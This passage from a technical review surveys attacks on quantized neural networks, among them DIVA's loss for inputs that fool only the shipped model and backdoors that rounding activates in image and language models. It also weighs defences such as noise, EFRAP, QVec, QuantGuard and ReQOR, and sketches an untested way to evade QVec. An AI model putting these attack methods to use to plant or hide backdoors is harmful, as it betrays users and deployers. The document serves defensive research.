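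Calibration makes an exact check harder. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the same text, the numbers differed slightly, which changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. A publisher therefore has to release the exact statistics. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's conversion on ordinary processors. AdaRound's results vary with the random seed, so an exact check of a vision model would need at least the seed and the calibration images. Nobody appears to have tried such a check on QuRA.

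A tester may not need to repeat the whole conversion if each block of weights can be converted separately. For a file with *N* blocks, *m* of them altered, checking *k* random blocks finds at least one altered block with probability

$$P \ge 1 - e^{-km/N}$$

If 1% of the blocks are altered, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching the attack. QuRA spreads its changes over every layer, so spot checks should work against it, but catching an attack that changes only a handful of weights would require checking nearly every block.

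All these checks need a trusted copy of the tool, because a second run of the tampered one could reproduce the backdoor. They also don't detect attacks on source models, in which a trusted tool correctly converts a malicious network and the result passes every comparison.

**Signing the tool** shows where it came from, which should help against packages that imitate a well-known name. It does not show that the code is harmless. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how attackers compromised the publishing process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and released four malicious versions through PyPI, the main download site for Python software. The attack did not involve quantization, but it used the kind of access that QuRA needs. According to an engineer quoted by the security company Socket, the project's own workflow had produced valid signed records of origin, which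 PyPI verified. Those records did not stop the release, but they helped investigators trace how the attackers got in.

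## Inputs that fool only the quantized model

An attacker can leave a quantized model unaltered and look for inputs that it classifies differently from the full-precision model. Conversion to 8 bits usually produces many such inputs, even when nobody has tampered with it. Repeating the conversion exactly can reveal tampering, but it does not protect against this attack.

### How often honest conversions change the answer

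The 8-bit ResNet50 that Hao and colleagues tested lost only two points of accuracy because the answers that quantization corrected offset most of those it broke. Adding the two groups gives the total number of answers that switched between right and wrong. The table shows this total and the net change for each of the team's three networks, out of 30,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Accuracy: source / shipped | Became wrong | Became right | Net loss | Total changed |
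|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% / 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 585 | 2,435 (8.1%) |
| MobileNet | 69.1% / 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 522 | 1,876 (6.3%) |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5% / 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 751 | 2,383 (7.9%) |

The accuracy scores of the full-precision and quantized versions put only loose limits on how many images change between right and wrong. The two versions of ResNet50 had error rates of 27.9% and 29.9%. If their errors had overlapped as much as possible, 2% of the images would have changed. If the errors had not overlapped at all, 57.8% would have.

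Hao and colleagues used quantization-aware training, so some of these changes come from retraining rather than rounding. They noticed that longer training made the full-precision and quantized models disagree more without improving accuracy.

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted public networks without retraining them, using the documented settings of ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, ExecuTorch and LiteRT, and compared each image classifier's answers with the source model's on 7,854 images. An 8-bit ResNet50 from ONNX Runtime lost only 0.15 points of accuracy but changed 4.07% of its answers. Quantization corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. In the remaining 100 or so of the roughly 320 changes, the network went from one wrong answer to another, a kind of change that Hao and colleagues did not count.

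File conversion alone did not cause the disagreement, because all 34 of Rane's strict 32-bit conversions matched the source model's answer on every input. But two 8-bit versions of ResNet50, made by the same tool but calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed with each other on 3.44% of the test images. A company that recalibrates its network therefore ships a model that its earlier tests did not cover.

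Most changes in the predicted label happen on images where the source model's two highest probabilities were close. In one of Rane's examples, the source ResNet50 gave a photograph a 14% probability of showing a golden retriever and 12% for a cocker spaniel. The LiteRT version gave the retriever 12% and the spaniel 16%. With DeiT tiny, a small vision transformer, 84% of the changes under LiteRT were among the 10% of images where the source model's top two probabilities were closest.

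Unusual inputs can make disagreement much more common. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, tested a small digit classifier converted to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite. It disagreed with its source model on 14 of 10,000 ordinary test digits, and on 542 when the team added simulated fog. Across all their tests, distorted or unfamiliar data produced more disagreement than ordinary data in 82% of cases. But two CIFAR-10 networks converted with the same tool disagreed more on the ordinary test set than on most of the distorted ones. Still, a disagreement rate measured on clean images could be far too low for a camera that works outdoors.

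### An attack that keeps the source model right

Hao and colleagues' attack, DIVA, searches for disagreement inputs on purpose. It starts with an image that both models classify correctly and changes the pixels to maximise

$$L(x) = p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x) - c \cdot p_{\text{shipped}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *y* is the correct label, the two terms are the probabilities that the source and shipped models assign to it, and *c* sets the balance between them. The search uses projected gradient descent, with 20 steps and a limit of 8 out of 255 on the change to each pixel.

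Suppose *c* is 1 and both models initially assign 95% probability to the correct label, so *L* is 0. An ordinary attack might push both probabilities down to 5%, which still gives 0. An image that leaves the source model at 80% and takes the shipped model down to 10% scores 0.7. The search therefore doesn't favor images that fool both models. In the paper's example, the altered photograph of a pineapple still looks like a pineapple to a person. The source model classifies it as a pineapple with 76.1% confidence, while the shipped model classifies it as a cairn, a pile of stones, with 79.2% confidence.

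A larger *c* puts more weight on fooling the shipped model and less on keeping the source model right. The attack worked well for values from 0.001 to 1, and 1 gave the best average. Raising *c* to 10 increased the share of images that fooled the shipped MobileNet from 95.1% to 98.0%, but across the three networks the source model was also wrong more often, which exposes the attack.

The team tested DIVA on 3,000 ImageNet photographs that all the models classified correctly, so disagreements that existed before the attack could not count as successes. An attack succeeded if it made the quantized model misclassify a photograph while the full-precision model still classified it correctly.

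| Attack | What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA | Both models | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA | The shipped model | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA | The parameters of neither | 30.3–77.2% |
| Ordinary attack on the shipped model | The shipped model | 30.2–50.9% |

On ResNet50, the ordinary attack fooled the shipped model 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.0% for DIVA. But in about 59% of those cases the ordinary attack also fooled the source model, so an operator who reran the image on the source model would see the error. Avoiding this lowered DIVA's success rate against the shipped model by 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points across the three networks.

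### Building a stand-in for the source model

An attacker who has bought the device can extract the quantized weights and scales, but still needs a source model for the first term of the formula. Hao and colleagues built a full-precision stand-in with the same architecture and trained it to imitate the shipped model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. For this they used 12,811 images that they had not used to train either the source model or the shipped one. The attacker then runs DIVA on the stand-in and the shipped model, and hopes that the real source model will behave like the stand-in.

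The stand-ins had an advantage, though, because the team fine-tuned its source models from public ImageNet networks and, where possible, started the stand-ins from the same weights. This setup is realistic, since many companies also build on public networks. If a company had trained its network from scratch, the stand-in would probably resemble the source model less, and the attack would succeed less often.

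If the attacker cannot extract the shipped model either, they have to build stand-ins for both models. The attack was much less reliable with these stand-ins. A stricter measure counts a success only if the shipped model's answer falls outside the source model's five most likely labels. On that measure, the attack succeeded 17.6% to 21% of the time and did worse than the ordinary attack.

### Face recognition on a phone processor

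In a more realistic test, Hao and colleagues attacked a face-recognition network that identified 150 public figures. The source model had 99.4% accuracy and the 8-bit version 99.0%. When the attacker had access to both models, DIVA succeeded on 98% of the faces. In one case the 8-bit model identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the source model still recognised Cage with 93.4% confidence.

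The team converted the network into a TensorFlow Lite file for the kind of processor found in phones. The file provides no gradients, so they took them from the simulated version used in quantization-aware training. The attack still worked, so leaving gradients out of the shipped file gives little protection if the attacker can rebuild a simulation. It was harder to control which wrong identity the model output. In a trial with ten people, the attacker could make the model output an average of only 8.3 of the 150 identities.

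The team made all these changes directly in the image data and did not print an altered picture or photograph a person wearing one. Distance, lighting and image compression could disturb such a small pattern. A physical version of DIVA would probably be harder to make than an ordinary adversarial object, because the camera image has to cross the shipped model's decision boundary without crossing the source model's, and the two boundaries are close together.

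DIVA is hard to detect only if the operator checks the source model alone. An operator who compares the device's answer with the source model's on the same image will immediately see that they differ. Hao and colleagues argue that this comparison takes a lot of work when thousands of versions have shipped. A company with one camera model could manage it, at least for a sample of its images.

### Adversarial training makes both models fail together

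DIVA's success rate fell sharply on a network that had gone through *adversarial training*, which means training on adversarially altered images. With *c* set to 5, DIVA succeeded on 12.8% of images, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary attack. The paper calls 1.5 the best setting for *c* and reports that its success rate was "10.1% higher" than the ordinary attack's. This presumably means 10.1 percentage points higher, or about 20.6%, because a relative increase of 10.1% would put the rate below the 12.8% achieved with *c* set to 5.

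These figures are low because the source model now usually failed on the same images as the shipped model. The shipped model still classified only 21.77% of the DIVA images correctly, although some of its errors would have occurred without an attack. Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shrinks the region between the two models' decision boundaries. The defence therefore makes this attack much easier to notice, but a camera that acts on the shipped model's answer can still be wrong.

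More recent work on brain-signal classifiers also found differences between versions with similar robustness scores. *AERIAL* (2026) compared full-precision networks with compressed ones that had kept their accuracy, and found them about equally vulnerable to attacks that targeted each version directly. For one network, all versions kept only 22–24% accuracy under attack. Differences appeared when *AERIAL* tested attacks made for one version on another.

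### Searching for disagreements before release

Engineers can run the same kind of search as a test before they release a model. Software developers call this *differential testing*, which means giving two versions of a program the same input and looking for different outputs. Ordinary adversarial images are a poor substitute for this search. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made 10,000 of them for each of three compressed digit classifiers, and an average of only 18.6 per classifier made the compressed model disagree with the original (*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*).

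DIVA needs gradients, which many device formats do not provide, so the main testing tools use the networks' outputs instead. Xie and colleagues (2019) observe in *DiffChaser* that the two models' decision boundaries nearly coincide, so an input on which the models disagree must lie close to at least one boundary. Their tool makes many noisy copies of an image, limiting how much each pixel can change, and scores each copy by the gap between the network's two highest outputs. It mixes pixels from copies with small gaps, adds random changes, and repeats until the models disagree or time runs out.

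DiffChaser works best with the output scores of both models. If the device does not reveal its scores, the search can use the source model's scores alone, and the tester needs only the shipped model's final label to recognise a disagreement. DiffChaser can also search for inputs that make one model give a particular wrong label. This worked 85.56% of the time on LeNet-5 and always on ResNet-20, which were small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 images respectively.

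A small gap shows that an image is near a boundary but not that the models differ there, and DiffChaser can spend a long time in places where they agree. DFLARE, Tian and colleagues' tool, compares the models directly. It needs both models' output probabilities but no gradients or internal values. For an image on which the models still agree, it calculates

$$H(x) = \frac{|p_f(x) - p_g(x)|}{0.001} + O(x)$$

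where *p*_f and *p*_g are the probabilities that the source and compressed models give to their shared answer. *O* is 1 if this pair of outputs is unlike any seen before, and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.87, the first term is 30. If a little blur changes them to 0.85 and 0.80, it rises to 50, and the program continues from the blurred image. Otherwise it goes back and tries another change, such as noise or a few random pixels.

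The novelty term can change the choice between two images only when their differences in probability are almost equal. Without it, though, average success fell from 100% to 83%, and the search needed about 55 times as many queries. Many quantized models give nearly the same probabilities as their source models at first, so the search probably needs another signal to keep moving.

DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image for 21 pairs of original and compressed networks, usually in under a second and with an average of 25 queries. On three quantized ImageNet networks, DiffChaser succeeded from only 12% to 21% of the starting images, despite using well over a thousand queries for each success. The comparison may favor DFLARE, because its published algorithm doesn't limit the total change to the image, whereas DiffChaser does. DFLARE's finding that enough blur and noise leads to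 a disagreement from every image is also weaker than DIVA's finding that pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 are usually enough.

DFLARE's published timings for one quantized CIFAR-10 network are also inconsistent. The main results give an average search time of 0.47 seconds, which implies that at least 90% of searches succeeded within five seconds. In a later test of shorter time limits, only 10.9% did. The later test used every test image instead of a sample of 500, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The 100% success rate is therefore better supported than the speed, at least for this network.

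The number of queries DFLARE needs to find a disagreement can help developers choose between models with nearly the same accuracy. When Tian and colleagues randomly altered larger shares of a network's weights, DFLARE needed fewer queries. They then made 13 pruned versions of one network, with accuracies that differed by no more than 0.13 points, and found that disagreements were much harder to find for some versions than for others.

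### Realistic distortions

*DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) searches among distortions that occur in practice, whereas noise and random pixels may produce images that no camera would record. It uses hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of wavelengths at each point and help drones and satellites identify crops or building materials. The team worked with experts in the field to simulate faults such as dead lines, missing wavelengths and stripes, and rejected any image that had lost too much information.

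DiverGet searches over the settings of these faults instead of over individual pixels. One version looks for large differences between the models' output probabilities, so it needs only those outputs. Another compares the activity of neurons inside the two networks, so it needs full access to both. The first version found more disagreements, but the second found a wider variety.

DiverGet's best search method found a disagreement for 41% of the image patches, compared with 11% for DiffChaser. Both tools had only 250 candidates per patch, far fewer than in the original DiffChaser experiments, which used populations of 1,000 for up to 100 rounds. The result supports DiverGet as a quick test on this kind of data but does not show how DiffChaser would perform with its usual number of candidates.

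DiverGet also found more disagreement after quantization-aware training than after post-training quantization, while Hu and colleagues concluded that quantization-aware training makes models more stable. Both results could be right, because the two teams seem to have compared different things. Hu and colleagues trained the source model itself with simulated rounding and then compared it with its quantized version. Haj Yahmed and colleagues apparently compared the original network with a version that had been trained further, which can change answers even without rounding. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company that validates a network and then retrains it for the device.

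### Newer tests and their coverage

Differential testing now extends to language models. The PrecisionDiff tool in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's gradients at two precisions to find prompt endings that produce a chosen behaviour at only one of them.

For image classifiers, Rane proposes a test that needs no search. Before conversion, the tester picks the 200 training images on which the source model's two highest probabilities are closest, then checks after conversion whether any of the 200 answers changed. This flagged all 40 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full set of images, and none of the 27 that changed nothing. A random set of 200 images caught 95% of the 40 but gave a less precise idea of how much had changed. With one version of ResNet50, the answers changed on 51 of the chosen images and 10 of the random ones.

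The test takes little enough compute to run on every shipped version, but it covers only images on which the source model is unsure. Hu and colleagues found 226 disagreements on CIFAR-10, all from 8-bit TensorFlow Lite models, where the gap between the two highest probabilities was above 95 percentage points. A test set of uncertain images would miss cases like these, which are arguably the most worrying because a product that refers uncertain cases to a person would not refer them.

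All the image tests above compare class labels. An object detector in a car also reports where each object is, so a tester has to decide how far a bounding box can move before the two versions count as disagreeing. Tian and colleagues mention this difficulty but did not test detectors. The image searches also used no street scenes and none of the newer 4-bit floating-point formats, so their success rates are at best a rough guide to what a tester would find in a driving system.

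### Retraining on the disagreements

Hu and colleagues tried to repair eight networks by adding the disagreement inputs to the training data, retraining the source model and quantizing it again. For four of these networks, the table gives the number of test images on which at least one quantized version disagreed with the source model.

| Network and data | Before retraining | Old ones remaining | New ones | After retraining |
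|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 540 | 47 | 354 | 401 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 536 | 100 | 380 | 480 |
| ResNet50, wildlife cameras | 469 | 24 | 438 | 462 |
| DenseNet121, wildlife cameras | 3,834 | 2,230 | 1,094 | 3,324 |

Retraining removed most of the old disagreements in three of these networks but created many new ones. The new ones are a better measure of the repair, because the old ones came from test images that the team had just added to the training data, and the network could have memorised them. New disagreements appear because retraining moves the decision boundary and rounding then shifts it slightly again, so a different set of images falls between the full-precision and quantized boundaries.

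Tian and colleagues tried to correct the shipped model's answers without retraining it. They trained a very small extra network to predict the source model's answer from the shipped model's output probabilities. On average, it corrected 32.7% of the disagreement inputs that DFLARE had found, but it introduced an error on 4.2% of the inputs where the models had agreed.

Their test set contained equal numbers of inputs on which the models disagreed and inputs on which they agreed, which makes the repair look better than it would in use. Suppose the models disagree on 4% of ordinary inputs, about the rate Rane measured for one version of ResNet50. Correcting 32.7% of these would remove 1.3 percentage points of disagreement, but creating new disagreements on 4.2% of the other inputs would add 4.0 points, raising the total to about 6.7%. At these rates, the repair reduces disagreement only if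 the models already disagree on more than about 11% of inputs.

Tian and colleagues also ran DFLARE again on six repaired networks. It still succeeded from every starting image but needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries. A product team can still use disagreement inputs to compare converters or reject a bad conversion, which seems more useful than retraining the network to try to eliminate them.

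### When a search finds nothing

A test on random images can support a definite statement about ordinary use. If *n* independent images show no disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate on such images is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For Rane's 7,854 images, the limit is about 0.04%, and it applies only to images of the same kind. In DiverGet's experiments, one quantized network showed no disagreements on the original test images but 110 on a much larger number of randomly distorted copies. The limit also doesn't apply to images chosen by an attacker, because an attacker does not choose at random.

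A failed search for the worst input is harder to interpret, because the search may have been poor. DiffChaser failed on roughly four-fifths or more of the ImageNet images on which DFLARE later succeeded. Someone who had only DiffChaser might have concluded that the compressed networks were nearly equivalent to their source models.

Gradient searches can also fail because a small change to a value usually leaves its rounded version the same, so the gradient is almost always zero and gives the search no direction to follow. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this makes quantized models look more resistant than they are, since an attacker can find inputs on a smooth full-precision model and transfer them to the quantized one. DIVA avoids the problem by ignoring the rounding step when it calculates gradients. A tester who reports that a gradient attack failed should therefore say how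 the attack handled rounding.

A tester can judge a search by planting faults and checking whether the search finds them. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) does this for tests of numerical software, adding known errors and counting how many the tests detect. For a quantized classifier, the tester could alter a few rounded weights until the model misclassifies some known images, then measure how often the search finds those images. Missing them would show that the search is too weak, while finding them would make a later failure to find other faults more reassuring, but only about faults of a similar kind. Ruling out every disagreement between the two models within a given distance of an image requires a proof.

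These searches are also a poor way to look for backdoors. DFLARE found disagreements in every pair of networks it tested, and nobody had tampered with any of them, so a disagreement is not evidence of an attack. A failed search doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because blur and random noise are very unlikely to produce an attacker's trigger.

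## Detecting and removing backdoors that quantization activates

Searching for inputs on which the full-precision and quantized models disagree is unlikely to find an attacker's trigger. Defenders can instead run a backdoor detector on the source model or the shipped model. They can also change the weights or the rounding so that quantization no longer activates a backdoor, even if they haven't found one.

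### Scanning the source model

Most detectors look for the effects of an active backdoor. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the trigger pattern. But the pattern has almost no effect until rounding changes the weights. In Ma and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers, the trigger sent fewer than 1% of images to the target class before quantization, so even a perfect search would have had no basis for returning it.

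A detector that reads the weights doesn't need the backdoor to be active. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave a language-model agent read-only access to the weights of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and asked it whether anyone had edited them. The agent flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. But other agents had made those backdoors by rewriting small groups of weights, which left unusually large values in a few layers. The outlier attack on language models might leave similar traces. Attacks that hide in ordinary rounding errors probably wouldn't, because Hong and colleagues' attacked classifiers had the same distribution of weights as clean ones. Nobody seems to have tried this kind of audit on a dormant backdoor.

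Users can also skip detection and apply a general backdoor-removal method to the source model. Li and colleagues found that this can weaken dormant backdoors, but that the results are unstable.

### Scanning the shipped model

Once quantization has activated a backdoor, a detector can in principle find it. *Quantization Blindspots* tested whether detectors still work on quantized networks, using an ordinary backdoor that is active at every precision. The trigger was a 3×3 white square, added to 10% of the training images. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

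The benchmark ran five detectors on each network, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which Ma and colleagues had also used. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned training images, which should produce different internal values in the network than clean images in the same class. Fine-Pruning normally removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, but the benchmark treated a large number of them as a warning.

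At 32 bits, Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors, one on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs. At 8 bits it detected neither, although the backdoors still succeeded 99.8% and 99.4% of the time, respectively. The other four detectors missed both backdoors at every precision, so their results don't show how quantization affects detection.

The benchmark used the detectors' standard settings, and the paper suggests that tuning might have helped. The published procedure also gives each detector only clean images, which may be a bigger problem. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures then have no poisoned images to find. The STRIP test uses a threshold that 5% of clean images score below, and it flags a model if more than 5% of held-out images score below that threshold. If the held-out images are also clean, about 5% of them will score below it whether or not the model has a backdoor.

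Neural Cleanse lost its signal after quantization. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the pattern it found for the attacker's target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across the classes. On the 8-bit network, all ten patterns had the same size, 27.9. One proposed explanation is that quantization creates flat regions where the search gets stuck.

A simpler explanation is the software. The experiment used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts only linear and recurrent layers. In ResNet-18, that means only the last layer, which would explain why neither clean accuracy nor attack success changed by even 0.1 points at 8 bits. PyTorch also does not normally pass gradients through a layer quantized this way. The search would then have had no information about the target class and would have optimized only for a small pattern, so all ten searches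 would end with patterns of the same size.

The 4-bit results support this explanation. In those tests, the benchmark rounded the weights but calculated in floating point, so gradients were available. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network, even though 4-bit rounding is much coarser. It missed the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 network, but quantization had reduced that network's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, so few people would deploy it.

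A tester can therefore probably avoid the failure at 8 bits by copying the quantized weights into a floating-point network and scanning that copy, which should contain both ordinary backdoors and any that quantization has activated. The benchmark instead recommends running detectors before quantization. That is reasonable for ordinary backdoors but would miss dormant ones. Neither scan is dependable, since Neural Cleanse flagged fewer than half of Ma and colleagues' quantized TensorFlow Lite networks, and the benchmark reports no false-alarm rate on clean models.

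### Adding noise to the weights

Because detectors miss so many backdoors, several teams have tried to remove backdoors without finding them first. The simplest method, which Ma and colleagues recommended, is to add random noise to the weights before quantization. The noise pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, so more of the attacker's rounding errors cancel. The defender needs only the source model and a noise level.

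The right noise level depends on the quantization step. In the earlier example, the step was about 0.0008 at 8 bits and 0.014 at 4 bits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is larger than the 8-bit step, so it changes how most weights are rounded. At 4 bits, the same noise would move only about 6% of the weights across a rounding boundary, if the weights are spread evenly within their intervals.

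*Quantization as a Malicious Task* tested noise against Hong and colleagues' jointly trained backdoor and what appears to be an image version of Egashira and colleagues' two-step attack. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.001 cut the two-step attack's success rate from 97.5% to 6.8% at 8 bits and to 31.4% at 4 bits, and reduced accuracy by only about 0.3 points. The jointly trained backdoor was harder to remove and still succeeded 65.3% of the time at 8 bits and 96.6% at 4 bits. Ten times as much noise lowered the 4-bit network's accuracy to 84.7% but left the backdoor's success rate at 97.3%.

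Noise has worked better on language models. The same noise level cut the rate at which an attacked Gemma-2B mentioned McDonald's from 92.9% to 2.7% in the LLM.int8() format. But the defender must choose the level without knowing what the attacker planted. When Seo and colleagues used noise of 0.0001, one attack still succeeded 47.6% of the time, while noise of 0.01 severely damaged the models. Neither team tested an attacker who had trained the model to withstand noise.

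### Reversing selected rounding directions

Li and colleagues' defence, EFRAP, changes how the quantizer rounds. They reasoned that the weights with the largest rounding errors are the most useful to an attacker, and tested this on ResNet-18 networks containing Ma and colleagues' backdoor. Reversing the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors cut attack success to nearly zero. At 8 bits, the networks mostly kept their accuracy. At 4 bits, the results varied between models and accuracy could fall sharply.

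Reversing the rounding of these weights also adds the least error. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.44 normally rounds down to 0.4, an error of 0.04. Rounding it up to 0.5 instead raises the error to only 0.06, whereas rounding a weight of 0.41 up to 0.5 raises its error from 0.01 to 0.09.

EFRAP learns which roundings to reverse, giving priority to weights with large rounding errors. It is also trained to keep each layer's output on clean images close to the original, much as AdaRound is. The defender needs control of the quantizer and clean, unlabelled images equal to about 1% of the training data. Li and colleagues tested it on image classifiers under six attack settings, and report that it also withstood attacks designed to evade it.

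Much the same team developed an alternative in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024). They report that neurons involved in the backdoor behave differently after quantization, even on clean images. Their method adjusts each layer's activations, the values passed to the next layer, to bring them back towards the source model's.

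### Subtracting the change that quantization makes

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* proposes a method called QVec, which quantizes the model once and measures how far each weight moves. It then moves the source weights a little way in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

$$\delta = Q(W) - W, \qquad W' = W - \alpha\delta, \qquad \text{shipped model} = Q(W')$$

*W* stands for the source weights, and α controls the size of the correction. The paper interprets δ as a direction from harmless to malicious behaviour, so subtracting part of it should move the model back towards harmless behaviour.

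A worked example suggests a plainer description. Let the scale be 0.1 and α be 0.3. A weight of 0.44 rounds to 0.4, so δ is −0.04 and the corrected weight is 0.452, which rounds to 0.5. A weight of 0.42 moves only to 0.426 and still rounds to 0.4. In general, with evenly spaced quantized values and a fixed scale, QVec reverses a rounding only if its error is larger than

$$\frac{1}{2(1+\alpha)}$$

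of a step. For an α of 0.3, the threshold is about 0.38 of a step, and about 23% of weights exceed it if the errors are evenly spread. QVec therefore does much the same as Li and colleagues' first experiment, but without EFRAP's protection for accuracy.

One of the paper's own tests is also consistent with this. When the team shuffled the values of δ within each layer, the correction worked best with an α of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the original δ. After shuffling, the large corrections no longer line up with the weights near a boundary, so reversing the same roundings requires a larger α.

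The table shows some of the paper's results for all four methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success. For QVec, the team required the model to keep at least 98% of the accuracy it had before the correction.

| Network and data | Attack | No defence | Noise | EFRAP | Activation correction | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | Joint, 8-bit | 88.4% / 96.6% | 91.5% / 46.9% | 91.4% / 47.5% | 92.3% / 9.7% | 90.6% / 0.4% |
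| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Joint, 8-bit | 60.3% / 99.7% | 59.2% / 4.9% | 61.0% / 6.8% | 61.0% / 7.3% | 58.4% / 1.5% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Joint, 4-bit | 67.9% / 97.9% | 71.1% / 93.3% | 85.1% / 1.5% | 85.5% / 1.3% | 82.2% / 14.3% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Two-step, 4-bit | 92.9% / 97.3% | 69.8% / 32.8% | 88.8% / 5.4% | 89.0% / 5.4% | 90.9% / 18.2% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | Two-step, 4-bit | 32.6% / 98.2% | 27.5% / 25.1% | 19.5% / 38.6% | 20.4% / 36.7% | 32.4% / 1.7% |

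No method is best in every case. QVec does better than EFRAP at 8 bits, where EFRAP left about half of the backdoor's effect in VGG13, but worse on the 4-bit MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10.

The QVec figures may also be optimistic. Among the values of α that keep accuracy high enough, the published algorithm picks the one with the lowest attack success rate, which a real defender cannot measure without knowing the trigger. The team also chose the noise levels partly by attack success.

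QVec also worked on language models. After an attack and LLM.int8() quantization, StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 2.7% of the time. With QVec, it did so 77% of the time, compared with 49% for the attacked source model. The paper describes general ability as preserved, which is generous in some cases. In the NF4 format, removing the McDonald's behaviour from Gemma-2B reduced its MMLU score from 38.9% to 31.9%. The paper excludes attacks that tamper with the conversion tool, such as Chen and colleagues' QuRA.

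### An attacker who knows about QVec

The QVec paper tested an attacker who knew the defence and trained the network to have a weight of about 10 in every layer, which makes the quantization steps much larger. (The paper gives the 8-bit scale as 1.43, but this is the 4-bit figure, 10/7. At 8 bits it would be about 0.08.) On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, QVec cut this attack's success rate from 91.9% to 8.0%. But the attack had already reduced clean accuracy to 61.2%, so few people would have used the model. A version for Gemma-2B did less damage, and QVec cut its success rate from 89.7% to 0.3%.

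A more direct attack seems possible, though nobody appears to have tested it. If the attacker keeps every weight within 0.38 of a step of its quantized value, QVec with an α of 0.3 reverses no roundings, and the shipped model keeps its backdoor. The attacker would have about 77% of the usual room to hide the behaviour in the source model. That is probably enough, since the GGUF attack in *Mind the Gap* still worked on NF4 with intervals three to four times narrower than the exact ones. The defender could raise α, but an α of 1 would reverse about half of all roundings and probably damage accuracy badly.

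Some attackers are more likely than others to know the defence. Dardini and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker: an outsider, who publishes a model and can only target common quantization settings, and an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows the exact quantization method in advance. The insider would probably also know about a defence built into the same pipeline.

### Repairing language models

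*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces QuantGuard, a more careful way of changing the rounding in language models. It uses gradient descent to adjust the source weights before an ordinary quantizer rounds them. The adjustment is designed to reverse roundings with large errors while keeping the model's output probabilities and weights close to the originals. The defender needs a small calibration dataset and enough computing power for the optimisation. The team tested QuantGuard on six language models in the INT8, FP4 and NF4 formats, against attacks that cause insecure code, inserted advertising or needless refusals. It reports that attack success fell to about the level of a clean model, with little loss of general ability.

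Methods that only change the rounding have trouble with the outlier attack, because no choice of rounding direction restores the small weights that the attack erases. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 can only become 0 or 0.1, and neither is close to the original.

Seo and colleagues' defence, ReQOR, adds a small correction to the quantized model's calculations instead. It needs the source model, the quantized model and 50 harmless prompts. The defender runs the quantized model on these prompts and records the input to each layer, then compares the source and quantized versions of each layer on its recorded inputs. This separates the layer's own error from errors carried over from earlier layers.

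ReQOR finds the directions in which the two outputs differ most and restores the source model's output in those directions:

$$f_{\text{repaired}}(z) = f_Q(z) + P\left(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\right)$$

Here *z* is the input, and *f*_F and *f*_Q are the layer's full-precision and quantized versions. *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen directions. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and its two versions differ by (0.30, 0.01) on one input and (−0.20, 0.00) on another. Nearly all the difference is in the first output, so ReQOR would correct that one and leave the second almost unchanged.

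How well this works depends heavily on which directions are restored. On Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the 32 main directions in each layer cut the success rate of a McDonald's attack from 76% to zero, while restoring 32 random directions cut it only to 64%.

Seo and colleagues compared the defences on the same attacked models. The first column of results gives the worst case across four small language models, three attacks that work within rounding intervals and three kinds of malicious behaviour, with each figure averaged over three formats. The second gives the average for the outlier attack. The last gives the change in MMLU score relative to the undefended quantized models in the interval tests, as a range from the worst model to the best.

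| Defence | Highest success, interval attacks | Average success, outlier attack | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.2% | 0 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | 58.7% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 6.2% | 65.6% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | 69.4% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8% | 6.9% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 11.3% | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

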